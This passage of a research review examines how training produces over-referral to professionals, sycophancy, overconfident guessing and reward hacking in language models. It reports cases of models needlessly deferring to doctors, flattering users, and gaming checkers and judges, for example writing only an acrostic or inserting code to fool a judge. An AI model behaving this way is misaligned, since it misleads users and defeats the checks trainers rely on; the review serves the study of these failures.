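GPT-5.6 Sol never used a disclaimer but referred people to professionals in nine answers out of ten. The overall disclaimer rate of 11% is higher than Sharma's 1% partly because a few models use disclaimers heavily, while 21 of the 41 use them in under 2% of answers. Rates also vary by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model in Sharma's study, gave a disclaimer in 81% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on the safety of medicines. The starting figure of 26.3% comes from that model alone, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

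### Do referrals follow need?

An assistant should refer users to professionals more often as their problems get worse. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants do this, using 840 handwritten statements. They took 42 symptoms from two standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and wrote five statements for each symptom at each of four levels, from absent to severe. In a mild statement, a user might report feeling jittery once that week and not worrying about it, while in a severe one the jitteriness lasts all week and the user can't control it.

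All eight models referred people far more often when a statement mentioned a mild symptom than when it mentioned none. Referrals kept rising with severity, but for several models the further increases were too small to be statistically significant. This may be because a model that already refers most people with mild symptoms can't refer many more people with severe ones. Every model also referred people who said "My energy levels have not changed much", which describes no symptom.

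The type of help recommended also varied. Physical symptoms such as dizziness led to more referrals overall than emotional ones, mostly to doctors. Half of the models rarely gave a helpline number, and when models did, it appeared on average two-thirds of the way through the answer. Benson and colleagues do not treat a higher referral rate as better or worse, because a symptom's severity does not by itself show how urgently a person needs help.

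A study of real patients' questions comes closer to an answer key. Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 227 queries that people had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. A physician and a psychologist rated the urgency of each. They judged 77 to be of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 then answered every query, and a judge model placed each answer on a five-step scale:

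1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer
3. advice to see a professional if symptoms persist or worsen
4. advice to see a professional
5. advice to see one urgently

Of the 908 answers, 97% were at step 3 or above. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent queries, so the strength of a referral did give some indication of need. The models also rarely left out an important referral. Only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency queries fell below step 4.

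The published counts also set a minimum for how often low-urgency queries drew an unconditional referral. GPT-4o gave 25 answers below step 4 to queries of low or intermediate urgency. Even if all 25 went to low-urgency queries, the other 52 of the 77 low-urgency queries (68%) drew an unconditional referral. The same calculation gives minimums of 66% for Claude Sonnet 4, 70% for Grok 3 and 26% for DeepSeek V3.

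Some of these referrals were warranted, because the low-urgency category includes complaints that a doctor should look at eventually. The judge model also assigned step 3 less often than human doctors did, so it probably counted some conditional advice as unconditional. Even so, three of the four models seem to send most people to a doctor whether or not online advice would be enough for now. Advice to seek care urgently was better targeted, appearing in only 15 of the 308 low-urgency answers.

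### Missed emergencies

Reducing referrals in all cases could worsen a more dangerous error, which is failing to refer people who need care. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives consumers health guidance, including how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions, each in 16 variations. For each one, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

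ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 52% of emergencies. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, reported that ChatGPT Health also told roughly 65% of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

The emergency figure covers only 64 answers about two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In those answers, ChatGPT Health noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, but reasoned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the researchers later tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, all 128 answers were correct. The errors seem to occur in emergencies that have to be inferred from a worsening trend. The forced choice may also have distorted the results, because an ordinary answer could recommend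 staying at home and also say when to seek help.

Missing information apparently caused many of the needless referrals. Among cases where the person could stay at home, ChatGPT Health over-referred 95% of the time when given only symptoms, and 34% when it also had test results, vital signs or examination findings. Most people asking from home don't have that extra information, so some caution is reasonable.

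Counting referrals would not have revealed the missed emergencies. If an assistant told someone with ketoacidosis to see a doctor within two days, Flathers' count would include that answer as a referral. A useful measure has to record how soon the assistant tells the person to go.

### What clinicians, lawmakers and users want

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. The professionals mostly supported referrals. One cited the duty to do no harm and argued that nobody can predict how a distressed user will take a model's reply, so the model should defer to a human. Another stressed that a professional can observe the person. But they also saw a drawback. One said that giving only a crisis number could make people feel as if "the AI is hanging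 up on them".

Mental health first aid trains ordinary people to help a distressed friend, and its guidelines give similar advice. According to Benson and colleagues, the guidelines advise referral when symptoms are severe, last a long time or disrupt daily life, and tell helpers to offer resources even to someone who is reluctant. They also warn against overwhelming the person with information.

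California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally but ignore the person's situation. However, the requirement covers only users who express suicidal thoughts, so it doesn't justify referring someone who is nervous about a new job.

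Users' reactions depended partly on whether they could act on the advice. One was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later thought it had been right, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared for her privacy and knew that a call could lead to a police visit. A third remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he aged. He hadn't asked a medical question, but the model replied only that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found advice to see a doctor "infantilizing" because he already knew that he could.

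These are a few interviews with people who volunteered, and they show what can go wrong but not how often. Both groups wanted referrals that fit the person, with local services and a choice of options.

### What links the habit to training?

All of these studies compare finished models, which differ in pretraining text, example answers, rewards and algorithms all at once. This means none of the studies can isolate the cause, though they do contain some clues.

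Models given identical prompts differ widely in how often they refer people to professionals. In Flathers' data on answers to clinicians, referral rates ranged from 18% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 96% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Rates also changed between versions, rising from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 and falling from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash. Developers pretrain on broadly similar text, so differences this large suggest that choices made after pretraining affect referrals. Disclaimer rates suggest the same. They fell from 91% of answers in Qwen 3.5 Plus to 45% in Qwen 3.7 Plus and 2% in Qwen 3.8 Max, while referrals stayed above 84%. If fine-tuning simply made models more or less cautious overall, the two rates should have moved together.

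The habit of referring people to professionals probably still has its basis in pretraining. People who give health advice online often end by suggesting a visit to a doctor, and texts for clinicians are written differently from texts for patients. A model could learn both patterns before anyone rates its answers.

Benson and colleagues found that telling a model to play a fictional character, without changing its parameters, cut referrals by more than half in most models. Fine-tuning may therefore have linked frequent referrals to the assistant's usual role. But a model would behave the same way if it had only learned from fiction how such characters talk.

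Training most plausibly causes over-referral through raters' cautious judgements. A rater who compares two answers about a headache cannot examine the person who has it. If the rater considers a missed serious illness 50 times as bad as a needless appointment, the answer with a referral is better whenever the chance of serious illness exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. A rater who ignores the time and money an appointment takes will prefer the referral at any risk above zero. These are easy to forget because the rater doesn't pay for the visit or wait for it.

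A written scoring rule has the same effect if it awards a point for recommending professional care and deducts nothing when the recommendation is unnecessary. Either way, answers with a referral would score slightly higher, and training could amplify that advantage as it does for any other rewarded trait. A referral that replaces the answer loses the credit the rater would have given for the content, while one added to a full answer takes only a sentence, which would explain why models so often give both.

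Each step is plausible, but these studies include no data on raters' choices or reward scores. The account also doesn't explain why disclaimers declined. Perhaps raters found them tiresome, or developers removed them on purpose. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause, because developers don't publish the relevant details.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An easy first step would be to run Benson's 840 statements through Olmo 3's published intermediate checkpoints, since Benson and colleagues tested only a finished 7-billion-parameter version. If referrals of people without symptoms jumped after SFT, the example answers would be the main suspected cause, and if they jumped after DPO, the preference pairs would be. The test couldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, because each stage changes both.

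Researchers could next measure the suspected bias directly. Clinicians would label a set of cases by whether the person needs a professional and how soon. Researchers would then make two copies of a good answer to each case, adding a referral to one and a neutral sentence of the same length to the other, since reward models tend to favour longer answers. Raters and reward models would judge both copies. Preferring the referral would be correct in urgent cases, but in cases that need no professional it would be the error that the cautious-rater account predicts.

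Researchers would then train models to test whether the error spreads. Starting from one SFT model and one set of prompts, they would compare three scoring rules. The first would ignore referrals, the second would reward every referral, and the third would reward only those the clinicians had called for and penalise the rest. They would run each rule with PPO, GRPO and DPO, repeat each run several times, and compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. If the scoring rule changed the referral rate by a similar amount under all three algorithms, the reward would be the cause. If the algorithms differed under the same rule, the algorithm would also be a cause. To measure how much the example answers contribute, the researchers would train a second SFT model on the same answers with the referrals removed.

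For a flat penalty on needless referrals to work well, the starting model would have to leave out referrals fairly often. Otherwise the penalty would often cancel out within GRPO's groups, as the penalty for false refusals probably did.

The researchers would need to report needless and missed referrals separately, using cases the model had not seen in training. If a penalty reduced needless referrals but increased missed ones, the model would only have become more reluctant to refer. If needless referrals fell without a rise in missed ones, the model would have become better at telling who needs help.

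## Why do trained assistants agree with users and sound too sure?

Unlike the studies of referrals, research on sycophancy includes data on raters' choices. Sycophancy is when an assistant agrees with users or praises their work when it ought to correct them. Overconfidence is a separate fault, in which an answer expresses more certainty than its chance of being right justifies. An assistant can show both in one conversation by stating a guess as fact and then abandoning a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it. Ratings could encourage both, because a rater who can't check the facts may prefer the more agreeable or more confident answer.

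In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes gave up correct answers even after stating high confidence in them. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Assistants also gave more positive feedback on poems and arguments when users said they had written them.

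### Do raters prefer agreement?

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used these features to predict which answer human raters had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

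The analysis didn't separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in three datasets, using a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. The gap in the table is how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

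| | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless, since raters should favour an answer that confirms a valid claim. But a reward model trained on many such comparisons could learn the broader rule that agreement earns reward. The clearest preference for bad agreement is on moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers.

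### When rater bias reaches the reward model

Shapira and colleagues, whose covariance formula gives the change in a habit's rate, also worked out when raters' choices lead a reward model to favour agreement. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $y_1$ be an answer that endorses the belief and $y_0$ one that corrects it, each drawn from the reference model's answers of that kind. The rater bias is the average log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement:

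$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right]$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. With unlimited data, $B(x)$ is therefore the average reward for endorsing the belief minus the average reward for correcting it. If $B(x)$ is positive, weak optimisation makes endorsement more common.

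Even if raters choose agreement in most comparisons, $B(x)$ may not be positive. Suppose all corrections are equally good, nine in ten endorsements are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the endorsement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average. Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction in which training shifts any habit, including agreement. At β = 1, the average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1.35 for endorsements and 1 for corrections, so agreement becomes more common.

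If real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a small positive bias does not guarantee a positive reward gap. When all true and predicted preferences lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, the bias $B(x)$ must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a positive gap. That corresponds to raters preferring the endorsement about 55% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the bias. Raters may like a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's mistaken belief, or they may share it. The second reason would matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They therefore conjecture that models trained on such ratings are more sycophantic than models trained on ratings by independent people, but they have not tested this.

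### How common are these reward gaps?

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps in three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's earlier answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate.

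The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, including the larger ones. The reward favoured correction on the remaining prompts, so training would not necessarily make a model more sycophantic overall.

To test whether the gaps predicted behaviour, the researchers applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell where it had favoured correction. This test is limited because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the answers. A PPO-trained version of the Llama model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version across all the prompts. That comparison fits the theory, but it involves only one pair of models and doesn't show that the gaps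 predicted which prompts PPO would affect.

Telling the model to support the user may also have made its answers more assertive or warmer, and a reward model could be scoring that style instead of the agreement.

Sharma and colleagues found related errors in the reward model for Claude 2. They compared its scores for persuasive answers endorsing 266 misconceptions with its scores for truthful answers. The endorsement scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 samples for its high score under another reward model.

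Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection made answers less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but reinforcement learning made them more likely to do so. The assistant was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derived a reward correction that here amounts to a penalty on any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example with the absurd endorsements, the average weights are 1.35 and 1, so the penalty at β = 1 is log 1.35, or 0.30 points.

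The ideal policy under this penalty endorses the belief no more often than the reference model does. Of all the policies that meet this condition, it is the closest in KL divergence to the one that training without the penalty would produce, so it loses as little as possible of what training achieved. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the reference model already had.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. With either penalty, the trainer has to recognise implied endorsement and know which of the users' beliefs are false. Otherwise the penalty would also discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are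 right.

### Judges with well-meant instructions

Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily remove the bias toward agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

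They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a judge that followed one set of rules per run. For each of 20 values, the rules emphasised the value in one run and its opposite in another. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers when the rules emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The rate was higher in the first case for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training.

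With a neutral judge, the figure was 37.9%, so emphasising a value added only about two points. The researchers had also chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that a scoring rule can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't show that ordinary scoring rules usually do.

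### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

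When a developer adds several rewards together, a small change in their weights can reverse the incentive. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary reward by 0.3 points and raises its user-feedback reward by 0.5. If feedback has a weight of 0.5, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05 points. At a weight of 0.7, it raises the total by 0.05, and training starts to make flattery more common.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other measures. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating, so a good result was weak evidence that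 the answers had improved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and planned to let volunteers try some models early. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. The case supports his concern but doesn't settle it, because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published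 no runs testing each change separately.

### Why guessing pays

A scoring rule can encourage overconfidence even without a rater. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever $p > 0$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

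The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Guessing then pays only if

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of nine points, the threshold is 90%.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining. A model can't infer a person's birthday from general patterns, so if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, they expect a pretrained model to invent an answer for at least 20% of all birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers who choose models by accuracy have a reason to prefer ones that guess.

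The same scoring rule can serve as a reward in GRPO. Suppose a model tries a hard question four times, producing one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The lucky guess gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so training discourages the honest answer as strongly as the wrong ones. If "I don't know" received half a point, its advantage would be 0.30 and each wrong guess would get −0.90. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards of this kind significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

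Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer also helps, but not enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

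The researchers also tried having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but cut its wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

### Confident wording

Human ratings can also favour confident answers. Suppose a rater prefers a confident answer to a hedged one unless they notice an error in the confident one. If the confident answer is wrong 40% of the time and the rater notices a quarter of those errors, the rater will choose it 90% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would score confident answers much higher than their accuracy justifies.

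*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. The evidence for this broad claim is less direct than the evidence on agreement. In Lamparth's experiments, training with a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate, while training without it changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always increase overconfidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a link between sycophancy and overconfidence when they screened values for their judge experiment. Of the 50 values that most favoured sycophantic answers, 76% involved a preference for overconfidence.

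### How much do current models guess?

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis took the questions each model failed to answer correctly and counted how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of these questions (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

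A low guessing rate doesn't make a model better overall, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. But a model can guess much less without losing much accuracy. In a test reported in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. By Artificial Analysis's formula, their guessing rates were 99% and 33%.

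Differences in factual knowledge do not explain all of the variation either. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about invented species of microbes and told them they could answer "NA". The rate at which models made up an answer ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The model that did so least often was gpt-5-nano, which did better than the larger gpt-5.

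Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models for sycophancy and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 48%. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised the average rate by seven percentage points, with no change to the models' parameters.

These figures, like the comparisons of referral rates, do not show what in training caused the behaviour, and some of the models also ran at different effort settings. Bhattacharjee's GRPO runs are better evidence about the cause because they changed only the judge's instructions, but they cover one small model and one algorithm.

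## What fails when a program checks the answers instead of a preference model?

A program that compares a final number with the known result gives no credit for flattery, confident wording or bullet points, so raters' biases can't affect the reward. But it gives the same reward to every answer that passes, with or without a useful explanation. If poor answers pass more often than good ones, training makes poor answers more common.

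Suppose a model must answer a question in lines whose first letters spell a given word, and a program checks only those letters. The model makes four attempts. Three try to answer the question, but only one of them gets the letters right. The fourth consists of the letters alone. The two attempts with the right letters earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. GRPO then gives each passing attempt an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt −1. The three attempts to answer the question average −1/3, while the letters alone get +1, so the update favours writing only the letters.

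### A corporate model that wrote only the initials

T-Tech runs its own assistant for more than 200 internal applications, mostly in Russian. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it from Qwen3-32B. Ignored instructions about format or content made up 37.9% of the failures that annotators found in the company's traffic. The team therefore built 26,000 training examples with checkable instructions, such as length limits and forbidden words, and had a language model write the checking programs.

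DPO on this data did not help an 8-billion-parameter model. It followed 76.5% of instructions on a Russian version of the IFEval benchmark after SFT and 75.0% after DPO, and its answers became about 1.5 times as long. The team then switched to GRPO and used the results of the programs' checks as the reward. Measured compliance rose quickly, but answers became much shorter and less useful.

In one example, the instructions required an acrostic spelling "EXAMPLE", and the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 Americans would have allergies if one in five Americans does. The model wrote only the seven letters, each on its own line, without giving the answer, 50. When the same team ran GRPO with a learned reward model on general requests, answers grew longer instead, because the model invented extra questions and answered them.

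The repair combines the two kinds of judgement:

$$R=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>\alpha\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le\alpha\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

$V$ is the checker's reward and $S$ is a reward model's score for the answer. The threshold α is the average score of eight answers that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave to the same prompt. If full compliance gives $V=1$, a good compliant answer earns 2, a poor compliant one 0.5 and a failure 0. In a group with one good answer, two empty but compliant ones and one failure, the advantages are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1, so training now discourages the empty answers. The threshold also limits the reward model's influence, because scoring far above it earns nothing extra. But if no answer in the group clears the threshold, the empty ones still earn more than the failures, and training still reinforces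 them.

With this reward, compliance reached 80.2%, compared with 79.4% for a length penalty and 76.4% for a penalty from a language-model judge. These figures come from another compliance test, so they don't measure whether answers became useful again. For the 32B model, training on instructions with the repaired reward raised the score on demanding general requests from 92.5 to 94.9 but lowered the score on the company's own requests from 66.0 to 64.3. The repair evidently prevented a collapse, but better compliance did not make the model better at the company's everyday work.

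A third run trained the model to call software tools. The reward was 1 for a call that exactly matched the reference, or for any reply without a call when the reference was plain text. The model learned to make a call when in doubt. The team kept the reward but added training examples in which the necessary tool was missing. This raised the model's score on recognising such cases from 78.3 to 88.5. The reward ignored the quality of text replies, yet they did not degenerate. Tsymboi and colleagues explain that an empty reply was no more likely to pass than a full one. A quality that the reward doesn't measure is therefore most at risk when losing it makes the check easier to pass.

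### Adding more checks

Developers can reward the neglected qualities separately, but adding rewards together gives the model new ways to raise its total. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search tool. Its reward had five parts. The model gained points for F1, which measures how far the answer's words overlap with the reference answer, and for using words that also appeared in the retrieved text. It lost points for searching too many times, repeating searches and making malformed tool calls.

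By step 1,000, the total reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The model was making about one search per question and scoring about 88% on the retrieved-text measure, so it appeared to search efficiently and support its answers well even as those answers got worse. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the length limit did not prevent a second collapse.

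The flaw was that a wrong answer could still collect the bonus and avoid the penalties. Verma made these parts depend on correctness:

$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

$B$ is the sum of the bonus and the penalties. It has no effect when the answer has no overlap with the reference, because $F_1$ is then zero, and it counts at 73% of its value when the match is perfect. OpenAI's reward for safe completions uses the same idea, multiplying helpfulness by safety. The method needs a model that already gets some answers partly right, because otherwise almost every answer gets zero reward.

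Removing all the extra reward terms and keeping only F1 also failed. The model searched excessively and collapsed by about step 600. It is less clear which of the extra terms mattered, because the run without the retrieved-text bonus ran out of memory and the runs without the search penalties never finished.

Some poor results in the book had causes other than the reward. The model failed questions that needed several searches because a limit on turns cut it off, and raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points.

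### When the checker is wrong

A checker is software and can have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) lists realistic ones, such as accepting the first number in an answer or treating printed text as proof that a program works. Its experiments indicate that optimisation can find and exploit such bugs, and it recommends attacking a checker with test inputs before training.

Checkers can also reject correct answers. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, initially used a rule that rejected common formats, such as an answer line in bold. The rule marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong in a batch of 49,600. Of the problems it labelled hard, the model had answered 23.6% correctly in a format the rule did not accept. A model could raise its score with such a checker just by changing its formatting.

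Language models often serve as checkers when answers are too varied for a simple program. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors, cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If these errors were random, a right answer would still earn an average reward of 0.84 and a wrong one 0.34, so training would be noisier but would still favour right answers.

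Real errors follow patterns that a policy can learn. In one study in the review, adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% when Llama-3-70B was the judge and 14.6% when GPT-4o was. Judges also share errors, so nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, reports that a policy learned to exploit a weakness in its language-model judge during reinforcement learning. The policy inserted increasingly complex code into its actions, which caused the judge to pass them by mistake. A general check on style stopped this exploit.

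### Rewards from a written rubric

Many requests, such as those for medical advice, have no single answer to check. For these, developers now often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion $k$, recording $s_k$ as 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

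Both the judge and the rubric can be flawed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources of error in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three leading models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

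At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. On medical questions, the share of this new credit that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. The most common error was giving credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

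The rubrics were still flawed with a stronger judge. The three reference models compared answers from before and after medical training that used the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

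The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding faults. A policy can earn points for what an answer contains by adding facts, headings and standard disclaimers. The study did not include retraining with rebalanced rubrics, so its evidence on the rubrics' role is correlational. Rubrics written by language models can also omit something essential, and *RubricArmor* (2026) gives cases where a poor answer therefore earns full reward.

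Training on rubric rewards produces the same rise and fall in answer quality as training on learned reward models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also scored its answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

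Their remedy ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are graded on the same criteria so that their rewards are comparable. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. But the best scores during training barely changed on medical questions, and the late science score was still ten points below the 67.5% peak of ordinary training. A developer who can occasionally check answers with a stronger judge would do better to stop training when that judge's scores peak.

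Some exploits appear much sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score for one feature at a time. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for a set format and step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failures, while self-praise was less common. The reward for real quality can help a feature spread before the policy starts to exploit the bonus.

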